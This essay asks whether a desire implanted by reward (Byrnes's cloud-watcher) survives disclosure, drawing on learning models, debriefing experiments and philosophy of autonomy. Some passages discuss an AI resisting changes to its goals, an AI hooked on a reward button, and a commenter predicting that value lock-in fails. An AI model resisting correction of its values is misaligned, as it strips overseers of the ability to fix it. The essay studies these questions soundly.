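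Byrnes considers the argument important but calls its conclusion only "a very strong default". An agent with goals about the distant future may also have other desires that lead it to accept a change or even seek one. He cites people as evidence. They fear indoctrination, and radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, but people are also often glad that their desires have changed over the decades and feel that they have grown wiser. He admits that a cynic might call this a rationalisation of something they couldn't have prevented. An agent may also want to keep its desires but be unable to.

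A commenter on the essay doubted that this evidence applies to an AI far more intelligent than any person. He argued that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. The objection is reasonable for such an AI, but it doesn't affect the case of the cloud-watcher, who is an ordinary person.

The same commenter explained why many desires give their owner no reason to preserve them. Suppose the quickest way to work goes through a passage that smells terrible. Your dislike of the smell gives you no reason to reject wearing a mask that filters it out, even though the mask would stop the dislike from affecting you again. But someone who cared about never walking through a smelly passage, whether or not he could smell it, would see that the mask wouldn't help.

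A liking for clouds is usually more like the ordinary dislike of a smell. It draws the cloud-watcher to the window now, but gives her little reason to care whether she will still like clouds in ten years. If a surgeon offered to remove the liking painlessly next week, the liking might not make her refuse. She would have a reason to refuse if she had promised herself to photograph every type of cloud before she turned eighty, or was campaigning to save the hill from a developer, because she might give up without her love of clouds.

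Her fear of being brainwashed could lead her to keep the implanted desire or to give it up. The fear would have made her refuse the implant if the experimenter had asked her permission. Once she has the desire, the same fear may make her suspicious of a therapist who offers to change her back, because it makes her resist changes to whatever desires she has at the time, however she got them. But if she thinks of the implanted desire as an intrusion and the therapy as a repair, her fear will incline her towards the therapy. This doesn't settle whether she would be right to keep the desire.

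### Lessons that people don't unlearn

The update rule assumes that every experience teaches. Byrnes thinks the brain makes some exceptions, and compassion is his main example.

Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a series of bargains. On the first day, Omega would put a slightly annoying speck of dust in an alien's eye and in return protect 100,000 people from HIV. Byrnes accepts. The offers get worse each day, and by the tenth, Omega would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens and in return give Byrnes's spouse a small bubble tea. Byrnes refuses, even though nobody would find out, because the thought of the aliens suffering is as immediately unpleasant to him as stubbing his toe.

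This is puzzling if people learn compassion from reward. The aliens live too far away for him ever to see or hear them, and they may not even have faces. Byrnes suggests that compassion develops like this:

1. The brainstem has innate detectors for people, which respond to such things as faces, voices and certain kinds of touch.
2. When these detectors respond, another part of the brain learns which thoughts and sights go with the presence of a person.
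3. When they don't respond, this part stops learning but keeps working. If a thought resembles what it has learned, it sets off the same innate reaction.
4. Someone can therefore feel for an absent friend or an imaginary alien, and no number of such thoughts teaches the brain that nobody is there.

In the update rule, this is like setting α to 0 whenever no person is present. An ordinary learned prediction would fade if someone kept thinking about absent friends and none of them appeared. Byrnes thinks this helps explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat their friends behind their backs.

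Byrnes calls the account oversimplified, and commenters questioned how compassionate people really are. One guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep accepting Omega's offers, and argued that most people behave well because they depend on others and might get caught. Another pointed out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day. Byrnes largely agrees. He claims only that compassion exists, not that it is common, and he thinks its existence needs explaining because one would expect a system that learns from reward to be indifferent. His explanation may be right, but the Omega story can't show that this mechanism is responsible.

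The cloud-watcher's case depends on which kind of learning stops. On Byrnes's account, a learned trigger for an innate reaction stops changing, while the value function can go on learning as usual. The reaction itself produces reward or punishment. Compassion lasts because the thought of someone suffering stays unpleasant, so the value function has nothing to correct.

In Byrnes's story, however, her liking for clouds came from an implant that rewarded her directly, and when it is off, nothing in her brain replaces that reward. People have no innate cloud detector that turns learning about clouds on and off. An engineer could deliberately freeze an AI's desire, but nothing in the story suggests that the experimenter's device does this.

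Her liking could still gain some protection if clouds came to trigger an innate reaction. Byrnes thinks the brain's prediction of such a reaction can cause it, which is how he explains trapped priors like that of the man who is afraid of dogs. If cirrus regularly calmed the cloud-watcher because she expected it to, the calm could keep rewarding her in the same way. But a strong enough reaction to the confession, such as disgust, could replace the calm and be just as hard to correct.

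### Wanting to stop wanting

Nothing so far prevents the cloud-watcher from wanting to be rid of her implanted desire. Many drug addicts want the drug and also want to stop wanting it. She might feel the same way if she lost her job for staring out of the window, or couldn't bear to think that the experimenter was still influencing her.

Byrnes discussed this possibility with a commenter on one of his essays about AI. He had described a way to make an AI want people to press a reward button, which he compared to getting a person hooked on a drug. He thought the plan was terrible and was interested only in how it would fail. The commenter doubted that a highly intelligent AI would keep wanting the button pressed, since addicts often wish they didn't want their drug, or look for a better one. The AI might likewise decide that this desire was foreign to its other goals and try to remove it.

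Byrnes replied that addicts want to stop because the drug interferes with the many desires that come from their other innate drives. His plan would remove the AI's other drives first. He compared the result to severe depression, in which a person's favourite music and the approval of popular classmates no longer appeal to her. With no other desires, the AI would have no reason to object to wanting the button.

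He also thought the AI would soon give up searching for a better drug. It might try other red buttons, but it would learn that only the real one gave a reward. He believed the commenter was imagining an AI that stops learning after training, whereas his would keep learning from every press.

This reply may work for his imaginary AI, but it makes the cloud-watcher's desire look less secure, because the experimenter left all her other drives intact. If Byrnes is right, whether she turns against the desire depends mainly on how much it interferes with the other things she wants. Ten minutes at the window each morning would interfere with very little, but six hours a day would disrupt her work, friendships and sleep, and each disruption would give her a reason to want the desire gone.

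Wanting the desire gone is not enough to remove it, though. To unlearn it she must keep looking at clouds with the implant off, which means repeatedly doing the thing she is trying to stop wanting. An alcoholic whom Allport quotes plainly disliked his craving, which he described as a spell of physical and mental illness. It still came back every three weeks and lasted several days, even after he had gone months without drink in confinement.

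### Whether reflection brings desires into agreement

Another commenter thought that reflection could do more than this. In a discussion of a different plan for AI, he and Byrnes argued about a child who loves sweets, eats far too many and feels sick. Byrnes said that the child really did want lots of sweets, and that feeling sick then changed the child's value function. The commenter accepted this but thought it left out something important. He thought the original desire was ill-considered, and saw the change as part of a process in which a person's desires come to fit together.

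He supported this with his own experience of opioids. He was so attracted to the drug that he was scared to take a second dose. Later, the idea no longer appealed to him, because he had come to see the good feeling as a lie that would ruin anyone who chased it. He thought the danger was getting stuck after learning that a drug feels good but before seeing that it isn't good.

He also thought that people who resist a change in their values usually do so because they distrust the process, not because the change is large. Once they see that the process serves what they care about, they often welcome changes they would have rejected if they had only been told the result. He expected the same of powerful AI. An agent whose desires conflict wastes effort working against itself, so he thought an agent would become powerful only as its desires came to agree. He predicted that any attempt to lock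 in a set of values would fail.

The commenter, in what he called a caricature, described Byrnes as thinking that people want to keep whatever desires they have, even a desire for sweets. Byrnes replied that it depends on the desire, and that an agent will resist losing a goal about the distant future but may not mind if other desires change. He is happy for marriage and parenthood to change what he wants, but he is afraid to try tobacco, even though he has heard that it helps people concentrate. He declined to say which changes are wise.

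His main concern was that an AI chooses its plans by the desires it has at the time. If it wants to wipe out humanity today and releases a plague tomorrow, regretting this the day after will not undo the harm. The commenter was less worried, because he expected an AI's desires to become largely consistent with one another before it did anything so important. He added that a clever enough agent would avoid destroying things it might later value.

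If the commenter is right, the cloud-watcher's desire might still last for life, because a love of clouds is compatible with almost everything else a person wants. Reflection would be more likely to weaken an implanted wish to gamble or to betray a friend. But the commenter's own case is weak evidence that reflection removes desires, since he had taken the drug only once. Someone who has had hundreds of rewards may agree with everything he says about the lie and still want the drug, as Allport's alcoholic still wanted drink.

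## Experiments in which people learn they were deceived

Psychologists often mislead their volunteers and tell them the truth afterwards, which they call debriefing. The experiment usually ends there, but in a few studies the researchers kept measuring to find out whether the effect of the trick had gone. These studies are the closest human tests of the cloud story, though none of them used an implant. Most of the tricks were brief, and the last measurement usually came in the same session.

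### False heartbeats

In the 1960s the psychologist Stuart Valins found that he could change what people thought attractive by giving them false information about their own bodies. Male students with microphones taped to their chests looked at ten slides of nude women while hearing what they thought were their own heartbeats but was actually a recording. The beat sped up markedly during five of the slides and stayed the same during the other five. Valins had told the students to ignore the sounds, but they found the five slides with the faster beat more attractive.

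In *Persistent effects of information about internal reactions*, Valins (2005) reports that he then told students the heartbeats were a deception. They believed him, but their preferences stayed the same as those of students who hadn't been told.

He thinks the students had persuaded themselves, which would work like this:

1. A student hears his heart speed up while he is looking at a slide.
2. He searches the picture for something that might have excited him.
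3. He finds something, perhaps the woman's smile, and likes the picture more because of it.
4. Valins tells him that the heartbeat was false. The smile is still there, so he still likes the picture.

Barefoot and Straub tested the second step in 1971. When they kept students from searching the slides, the false heartbeats had no effect on the ratings. Students who had plenty of time to look preferred the slides that came with a change in heartbeat.

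Beck, Elliott and colleagues (1988) make this less certain in *False physiological feedback and emotion*. They got the usual effect with only five seconds of feedback, which Barefoot and Straub had considered too short for such a search. They mainly investigated a different possibility, that students simply give the ratings they think the experimenter wants. But a student who only wanted to please Valins had little reason to keep giving those ratings after Valins admitted the deception.

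False heartbeats don't seem to change stronger feelings as easily. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* reports an attempt to repeat studies in which people looked at slides of snakes while hearing heartbeats that suggested they were calm. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure of fear.

If Valins is right about self-persuasion, the cloud-watcher could keep liking clouds in the same way. The implanted desire made her look at them, and while looking she may have noticed how cirrus turns pink before sunset. She has no reason to doubt what she saw just because of the confession.

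### A painkilling cream with no painkiller in it

The experiment in *Conditioned Placebo Analgesia Persists When Subjects Know They Are Receiving a Placebo* (Schafer, Colloca and Wager, 2015) is more like the cloud story because it trained a feeling through repeated experience. The researchers gave 40 volunteers two creams and told them that the blue one contained a painkiller. Both creams were petroleum jelly and differed only in food colouring.

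The experimenter made the blue cream seem to work by secretly turning down the heat. After applying each cream, he held a small heated plate to the volunteer's forearm for 20 seconds at a time. He used temperatures that she had earlier rated between 50 and 60 on a 100-point pain scale for the plain cream, and temperatures she had rated between 10 and 20 for the blue cream. Half of the volunteers felt the reduced heat 56 times over four days, and the other half felt it eight times in one day.

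He then tested both creams at the same medium heat. Partway through, he confessed that the creams were identical, that neither contained a painkiller, and that he had lowered the temperature for the blue one. To prove it, he made some blue cream in front of the volunteer by stirring food colouring into the plain cream. He waited 15 minutes, then continued the test. All the volunteers later said the demonstration had convinced them.

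| | Four days of training | One day of training |
|---|---|---|
| Extra relief expected from the blue cream, before the confession | 53 points | 40 points |
| Extra relief expected, after the confession | 6 points | 5 points |
| Relief felt before the confession | Yes | Not statistically significant |
| Relief felt after the confession | Yes | Not statistically significant |

The volunteers almost completely stopped expecting relief, but those with four days of training still felt less pain with the blue cream. The relief people expected did not predict how much they felt, even before they learned of the deception. Wager said in an article from the University of Colorado Boulder that a placebo at first needs both belief and matching experience, but that once the brain has learned to respond, it can keep responding without the belief.

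The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue expects the same of the cloud-watcher. The result is also stronger evidence than earlier studies in which placebos helped people who knew what they were taking, because Schafer and colleagues did not encourage their volunteers to think a placebo could help. In one of those earlier studies, patients with irritable bowel syndrome improved on pills that the researchers had described as inert, but the researchers had also given them that encouragement.

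The comparison between long and short training is weaker than it looks. The short group had no significant relief before the confession, so it had little relief to lose. The confession raised pain with the blue cream by a similar amount in both groups, about 2 points out of 100. Schafer also ran every session himself and knew how much training each person had received.

The order of the creams also mattered. Volunteers who began with the blue cream got no significant relief from it at any stage, perhaps because they had felt nothing worse to compare it with. Those who began with the plain cream allow a fairer comparison of long and short training, because both groups had relief before the confession. Afterwards, only the long-training group still had it. But each group had only ten people, and the difference between them was not significant. The experiment is decent evidence that a trained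 feeling can outlast the belief that came with it, but weak evidence that longer training helps it last.

### Shocks that have stopped

Researchers who study fear usually teach people to dislike something rather than to like it, and they don't hide the shocks they use. Participants are later told only that there will be no more shocks, which is more like telling the cloud-watcher that her implant is off than telling her that she has one.

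Luck and Lipp (2015), in *A potential pathway to the relapse of fear?*, taught people that one signal came before an electric shock and another didn't. They then told some participants that the shocks were over and removed the electrode. Two bodily signs of fear, sweating and a stronger startle reflex, fell immediately. But the news had no effect on how unpleasant they rated the signal.

The volunteers might have been giving the answers they thought the researchers expected. To check, Luck and Lipp described the experiment to a separate group and asked what would happen. This group predicted that the dislike would fade and the bodily fear would continue, the opposite of the actual result.

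In *To remove or not to remove?* (2015), Luck and Lipp repeated their experiment with 78 students. The signals were photographs of men with neutral expressions. Each photograph appeared eight times during training, for six seconds each time. One man's photograph always ended with a shock, which each student had set to be unpleasant but not painful, and the other man's never did. The students used a dial to rate each face as it appeared.

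Halfway through, an experimenter came in, supposedly to check the electrodes. She told one group nothing about the shocks and two groups that there would be no more. In one of those two groups, she also removed the shock electrode. Both groups that heard the news no longer sweated more at the face that had come with shocks, whether or not they still wore the electrode. Again, the news did not change their dislike of the face. Nine students said afterwards that they hadn't believed the experimenter, and seven of them had still been wearing the electrode.

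FORRT, which keeps an online record of replications, lists this as the only replication of the original experiment, so the finding about dislike needs a test by other researchers. Findings about the fear already differ somewhat. Luck and Lipp mention a 2012 experiment by Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt in which sweating changed immediately after the news, but the startle reflex took two more trials to change.

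The split between fear and dislike makes sense if the fear was mostly an expectation. Someone who sweats because she expects a shock has no reason to sweat once she hears that none is coming. Her dislike of the face doesn't depend on a prediction, and the news doesn't contradict it, since the face did come with eight shocks. Luck and Lipp (2017), in *Verbal instructions targeting valence alter negative conditional stimulus evaluations*, found that instructions aimed at the dislike itself changed it but had no effect on how readily the fear came back after a new shock.

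The effect of the news on fear may also be short-lived. *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training* describes an experiment in which one group was told that the shocks were over, another was told this and had the electrode removed, and a third was told nothing. The next day the researchers showed everyone the signals again, first without the electrode and then with it, and finally gave one unannounced shock. The news had made fear fade faster on the first day, but it hardly affected how much returned on the second.

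A brain-imaging study complicates Byrnes's claim that only reward changes the value function. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, people saw one image that came with a shock 30% of the time and another that never did. The images swapped roles three times. The researchers told one group about each swap, while the other group had to learn of it from the shocks. The announcements affected learning in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, areas that many neuroscientists associate with estimates of value, but not in the amygdala, which is important for fear. So being told something may change part of the system that learns values, while another part may change only through experience.

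### Success and failure that never happened

Beliefs about oneself should be easier to correct than feelings, because the truth contradicts them directly. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested this in two experiments with 60 high-school girls and 144 female undergraduates. The participants did an unfamiliar task that required telling things apart. The researchers told some that they had succeeded and others that they had failed, then explained that these results had been assigned at random beforehand.

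This explanation, which Ross and colleagues call outcome debriefing, left much of the false impression in place. Participants still judged their performance and ability partly by results they knew were invented. In the second experiment, other students watched the task and overheard the debriefing, and their opinion of the participant persisted too. These observers' own pride was not at stake, so wounded or flattered pride can't fully explain why the impressions lasted.

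Process debriefing, in which the researchers also discussed how a first impression can outlast the evidence for it, worked better and was generally enough to remove the participants' false beliefs about themselves. This is probably because people look for causes of what they are told. Someone who is told that she failed may remember being bad at puzzles as a child and take that as the explanation. After outcome debriefing, she knows that the failure wasn't real, but she still remembers being bad at puzzles. Process debriefing also gives her a reason to distrust the conclusion she drew from that memory.

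In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. They asked some participants to write down why this might be so, and later told everyone that the cases were fictitious. Participants' beliefs about firefighters persisted after the debriefing, which Anderson and colleagues attribute partly to the explanations people had constructed. A good explanation of why risk-takers succeed as firefighters doesn't refer to the two invented cases, so people can still find it convincing after learning that the cases were false.

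In her dissertation, Stefanie Miketta reports that people who received false negative feedback felt worse and saw more hostility in others, and that debriefing failed to undo the harm.

The experimenter's casual remark about an implant is a bare outcome debriefing. A process debriefing would add that the cloud-watcher will probably still want to look up tomorrow and will think of good reasons to do so, some of which the training produced. Judging by Ross and colleagues' experiments, this should do more to correct any belief that she was born with a love of the sky. It may do less to stop her enjoying the view, since the experiments measured beliefs, not likings.

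### Changing one's mind about invented groups

People can also change their stated opinion while their automatic reaction stays the same. In *Easier Done Than Undone*, Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006) told students about two imaginary peoples, such as the Niffites and the Luupites. One was peaceful and civilised, and the other was savage and had massacred the first.

To measure preferences, the researchers asked the students to rate each group and gave them the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort names and words as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, the good group's names share a key with pleasant words, and in another, the bad group's names do. Someone who is faster in the first round automatically associates the good group with pleasant things, whatever she says about it.

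In the experiment closest to the cloud story, 48 Yale students learned the descriptions and took both tests. The experimenter then claimed that an error in the computer program had swapped the descriptions of the two groups. She asked some of the students to retake the tests assuming that the good group was bad and the bad group good. Their ratings reversed, but their reaction times still favoured the group first described as good. The small drop in this automatic preference was not statistically significant.

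Those students might have been humouring her, so Gregg and colleagues tried again with 48 students in Würzburg. Some of them read a long, vivid sequel in which the aggressors overthrew their dictators and became peaceful democrats, while their former victims turned to terrorism and murdered the aggressors' president. Stated preferences reversed again. The long sequel did not weaken automatic preferences, but a short instruction to suppose that the groups had swapped characters weakened them somewhat without reversing them.

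In two earlier experiments, telling students to suppose that one group was good had been enough to create an automatic preference for it. The researchers therefore concluded that such a preference is easy to create with words but hard to undo with them. They compared it to a blurry picture of a Dalmatian, in which you can't help seeing the dog once you have made it out.

Petty and Jarvis trained people to prefer one photographed face, then suggested that the man in the other photograph shared more of the participants' opinions. Only the shared opinions affected how participants rated the men, but a test of automatic reactions showed effects of both the shared opinions and the training.

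Mann and Ferguson (2015), in *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, found an exception. Someone might read that a man broke into a house, and later learn that the house was on fire and he went in to rescue a child. The second fact changes how the reader understands the break-in itself. Across seven experiments, participants who reinterpreted earlier information in this way completely reversed their automatic reaction to the person. When new information didn't prompt a reinterpretation, the change was much weaker, according to the researchers' summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

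Wyer, in *Easier Done than Undone… by Some of the People*, used materials Gregg had supplied and similarly concluded that automatic preferences between the groups could change, but only if people went back over the original evidence. This may explain why the long sequel had so little effect. It didn't deny or reinterpret the massacre, so the first story kept its meaning.

Reinterpretation can leave some associations unchanged. Korkmaz and Ferguson (2022), in *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors*, studied how people react to someone who harms one person to save another. Learning the good reason for the harm reversed participants' automatic evaluations of the person who caused it, but they still associated that person with threat. *Did he or didn't he?* describes an experiment on whether retracted information still affects people's impressions. Participants read 27 statements about a man called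 John. In one version, an early statement described something bad he had done, and a later one retracted it. The paper describes the evidence that the retracted statement continued to influence participants' impressions of John as "mixed".

The cloud-watcher's confession may leave her automatic reaction unchanged, as the sequel did, because it doesn't change what clouds are. But it does change the meaning of every afternoon she spent at the window, because a stranger pressing a button caused what she took for delight in the sky. If she goes back over those afternoons one by one, her automatic reaction might change faster than the optimist expects. However, participants in these experiments had only read about imaginary people for a few minutes, while she had been rewarded hundreds of times. Reading can probably undo the effects of reading more easily than the effects of an implant.

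### A writing assistant with opinions

The most recent large test involves a deception many people could encounter at work. In 2023, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues found in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* that people who wrote with the help of an AI that favoured one side came to favour that side themselves. In 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and others published two experiments, with 2,582 participants in all, that tested whether telling people about the AI's bias would help. Dolan (2026) reports the results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

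In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. As some of them typed, an assistant suggested phrases in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. Afterwards, their opinions were almost half a point more favourable to testing on a five-point scale than those of people who had written without the assistant. Opinions shifted even among the 30% or so who had accepted no suggestions. They shifted less among people who had only read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing.

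The second experiment covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task to measure how far each person's views moved. They warned some participants about the assistant's bias in advance and told others right after they finished writing. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the shift.

Most people who saw biased suggestions thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. This may partly explain why the debriefing failed, because someone who thinks a biased program did not influence her sees nothing to correct. The cloud-watcher's situation differs because the experimenter tells her about both the device and its effect on her.

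Keeping the opinion is also not obviously a mistake. An argument for fracking may be a good one even if a biased program suggested it, and by the end of the essay the participant had argued for fracking in her own words. The researchers can't yet say why writing changes opinions. People may adjust their views to match what they wrote, infer their views from it, or find one side's arguments easier to remember. The researchers also measured only short-term effects, so the opinions may have drifted back within a week.

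### When a discredited message regains its force

The cloud-watcher's interest may recover even if it drops sharply after the confession. Social psychologists call a similar recovery in persuasion the sleeper effect. A person hears a persuasive message and then learns that its source is unreliable. At first the message hardly changes her mind, but some weeks later she agrees with it more than she did on the day she heard it, without having heard any new arguments.

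Carl Hovland and his colleagues described the effect in the 1940s, after studying how propaganda films influenced American soldiers. Later researchers often failed to reproduce it, and some doubted that it existed. In the 1980s Anthony Pratkanis, Anthony Greenwald and others found that it appeared fairly reliably if people learned about the source after taking in the message, but not if they learned about it first.

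Their explanation is that the message and the warning have separate effects, and the warning's effect fades faster. Suppose the message moves someone 4 points towards agreement and the warning about its source moves her 3 points back, so she starts 1 point in favour. If a month later the message still moves her 3 points but the warning only 1, she is 2 points in favour. The spontaneous recovery of an extinguished desire may work the same way.

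In the cloud story, the training comes before the confession, which is the order that favours a sleeper effect. But people in these experiments gradually stop connecting a message with its source, and a dull source is easy to forget. The cloud-watcher is unlikely to forget a man who put a radio in her head. If her interest recovers, it will more likely be because the memory upsets her less than because she has stopped connecting him with clouds.

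### Changing a liking through the brain

Researchers have also changed people's likings without surgery, by training their brain activity. In neurofeedback, a person watches a signal driven by her own brain activity and can learn to strengthen it without knowing what it represents. Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2016), in *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region*, used this method on the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of each half of the brain. They had identified one pattern of activity there that accompanied liking a face and another that accompanied disliking one. Participants repeatedly produced one of these patterns while looking at faces they felt neutral about, and came to like the faces more or less than before, depending on the pattern.

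Of the experiments here, this one uses the method closest to the experimenter's. Both methods repeatedly pair an ordinary sight with an event in the brain until the person feels differently about what she sees. The published abstract includes no test of whether the liking for the faces survived an explanation of the training. Such a test would be valuable and would need little extra equipment, since the researchers would only have to explain the procedure and ask for the ratings again.

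In *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic*, Olson, Cyr and colleagues (2022) used conjuring techniques to convince 59 people that a sham brain-reading machine could infer their preferences and detect their errors. Each person then received a randomly chosen verdict on their brain's attitude to charity. About 80% offered reasons why the verdict might be right, and their attitudes moved towards it. The amount they donated did not change.

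The cloud story is hard to test because telling the cloud-watcher about her implant also tells her that her reward system now responds to wispy clouds. Hearing this might by itself make her feel fonder of them. A careful experimenter would therefore tell the same thing to a second group of people who had never had an implant. If they began to enjoy clouds too, the disclosure itself would have caused some of the liking that seemed to survive it in the first group.

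### What seems to decide the outcome

The table sorts the main results by what happened once people knew the truth.

| Outcome | What people had learned or come to feel |
|---|---|
| It stopped or reversed at once | Expecting relief from the cream (Schafer and colleagues); sweating at the face that came with shocks (Luck and Lipp); the stated preference between two invented peoples (Gregg and colleagues); the automatic reaction to someone whose actions took on a new meaning (Mann and Ferguson) |
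| It was still there later in the session | Liking for the slides (Valins); pain relief after four days of training (Schafer and colleagues); dislike of the face (Luck and Lipp); beliefs about one's own ability after outcome debriefing (Ross and colleagues); the automatic preference between the peoples (Gregg and colleagues); opinions picked up from the writing assistant (Dolan) |
| It weakened and came back | Fear of the shock signal, the next day; agreement with a discredited message, some weeks later |

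A reaction that consists of expecting something tends to stop as soon as people learn that it won't happen. People who hear that the cream is jelly stop expecting relief, and people who hear that the shocks are over stop bracing for them. The opinions people give when asked can change just as fast. The cloud-watcher may immediately tell the experimenter that she no longer cares for clouds.

Feelings that don't depend on such an expectation tend to last, especially if the person has found her own reasons for them. The students who liked a slide could point to something in the picture, and the people who had written an essay had made the arguments themselves. The cloud-watcher's liking should be most likely to last if she can say what she likes about clouds without mentioning how she came to notice them.

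The effect of the news seems to depend more on what it changes than on how convincing it is. Schafer's volunteers saw the proof for themselves and still felt relief. Mann and Ferguson's participants only read about a stranger, but what they read gave his earlier actions a new meaning. Process debriefing may also work by changing how people understand the thoughts they had after the trick.

The results for returning reactions have time in common, since both needed at least a night to appear.

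Almost all of these measurements are ratings, reaction times or bodily responses. They are more relevant to whether the cloud-watcher would still glance up at a streak of cirrus or enjoy it than to whether she would keep giving up her Saturday mornings for it. Olson and colleagues did measure something that cost people money, but the implanted attitude had no effect on it even before anyone revealed the deception.

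## Whether the desire is still the person's own

Unlike Schafer's volunteers, who had nothing to decide about the relief they still felt from the blue cream, the cloud-watcher must decide whether to keep spending her Saturday mornings watching clouds. She knows how she came to like them, and she likes them anyway. It might help her to know whether the desire is really hers, but philosophers mean different things by this. Some mean that the desire is rational. Others mean that she is autonomous (roughly, self-governing) when she acts on it, or that she is morally responsible for what it leads her to do. The answers can differ, since people are often to blame for acting on irrational desires.

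### Whether the facts would extinguish it

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, proposed a test of whether a desire is rational in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a moment when they could affect the desire. The desire is irrational if this process would extinguish it, and rational otherwise. Brandt wanted the test to be free of value judgements, so nobody may use praise, threats or moral argument to influence the result.

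Suppose the cloud-watcher tries it. Each time she feels like going to the window, she pictures the man behind the mirror with his thumb on the button, and reminds herself that the button made those afternoons so pleasant. If a month of this would end her interest in clouds, Brandt would call the desire irrational. The desire could easily survive the evening of the confession and still end later, so it may be irrational even if the optimist is right that it doesn't stop at once.

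If the update rule is right, unrewarded looks at the sky weaken her desire, but reflection doesn't. Brandt would then have to call the desire rational even if a dozen such looks would extinguish it.

Brandt's test may also count too many desires as irrational. A child whose parents punish him for playing may become an adult who dislikes fun. Brandt would call this dislike irrational, because the adult has generalized from an accidental connection between play and punishment in his childhood. But people acquire many of their tastes through such accidents, and one can imagine reflection weakening almost any of them. Brandt replied that a desire is irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". Adrian Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that this doesn't separate actual from imagined weakening, because what "would"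 happen is still only imagined. Piper's objection seems too strong, because the cloud-watcher can spend a month reflecting on her desire and find out whether it ends.

A more serious difficulty is that some foolish desires survive any amount of information. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, discusses John Rawls's example of a man who knows he could do important mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. Reflection can even strengthen a desire. Someone who craves wealth because she grew up poor may crave it more when she thinks about her childhood, and the cloud-watcher might keep watching out of defiance.

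Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* distinguishes two ways to read the test. On the "democratic" reading, any desire that survives the test is rational for that reason alone, so the grass-counter's desire is rational if he keeps it. On the "elite" reading, a desire survives because it was already rational. Brandt could then criticise the grass-counter, but he would need a separate account of what makes a desire rational.

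The philosophers David Velleman and Allan Gibbard raised a different objection, that a fact may extinguish a desire without discrediting it. Cloud droplets form around specks of dust, salt and soot. If the cloud-watcher thought about this vividly enough, the sky might begin to look dirty to her, but it would be odd to conclude that she had been irrational to enjoy it. The man behind the mirror might spoil the view in the same way, simply because he is unpleasant to think about. A defender of Brandt could allow only facts that bear on whether clouds are worth looking at. But choosing those facts requires a view about what makes clouds worth looking at, and Brandt hoped to avoid relying on such a view.

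### Whether she feels alienated from it

John Christman gives more weight to the person's own response to how the desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020) sets out the conditions he proposed in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must also not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational.

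The cloud-watcher seems to fail these conditions. She might have been happy to acquire a taste for clouds, but she would have resisted a stranger putting a radio in her head to give her one. Nothing she does later can change that, so she would still fail the conditions after fifty years of contented cloud-watching.

Christman's later account, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), makes it easier for her desire to count as her own. A desire is autonomous if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting properly on herself and the desire's history. To be alienated, she would have to feel that the desire was foreign to her and want to disown it, not just think she might be better off without it. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains that finding this out takes sustained reflection, so her anger on the first evening wouldn't settle the matter. It adds that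 she need not be able to give the desire up. Christman thinks that some commitments define people so completely that it would be unrealistic to require that they be able to reject them.

The obvious objection is that a manipulator may have shaped how the person judges the desire as well as the desire itself. If the implant had also rewarded her for thinking that implants are harmless, she would feel no alienation, but only because of the manipulation, so this wouldn't show that the desire was her own. Christman can reply that such an implant inhibits self-reflection. But a manipulator could change her standards without impairing her ability to reflect. She would then apply the new standards competently and approve of everything he had done.

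In Byrnes's story the experimenter couldn't do this directly, because he could see where she looked but not what she thought. Her views about privacy and consent are the ones she had before the training. The implant may still have influenced them indirectly, since she has spent ten years with friends who watch clouds and has come to see herself as a lover of nature. She could allow for this by talking to someone who knew her before the training and has no interest in clouds.

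### Whether she stands behind it

Harry Frankfurt thought that how a person came to have a desire makes no difference, at least to moral responsibility. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, discusses Frankfurt's example of a willing drug addict. The man's craving is so strong that he will take the drug whatever he thinks about it, but he is glad to have the craving and identifies with it, so he may still be to blame for taking it. An addict who hates her craving and experiences it as an outside force may not be fully responsible.

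Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt's claim that if a man is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt adds that the desire must fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's mind. On this view, the cloud-watcher's desire for clouds could be her own on the morning of the confession, foreign to her that night, when the thought of it makes her feel sick, and her own again by summer. Her urge to look up might be equally strong throughout.

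Critics object that her approval must also have come from somewhere. If someone had implanted the approval too, it would hardly show that the desire is her own, and any further approval of that approval would raise the same doubt. Frankfurt replied that a decisive commitment settles the matter at every level at once. But that doesn't answer the worry that a manipulator could implant the commitment too.

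Talbert agrees with Frankfurt that a manipulated person can be to blame, but defends this without relying on levels of approval. Suppose the cloud-watcher promised to meet her nephew's train but left him waiting for an hour because she was watching the sky. She treated the view as a good enough reason to let him down. Her nephew can resent how little his time mattered to her without knowing where she got her taste for clouds.

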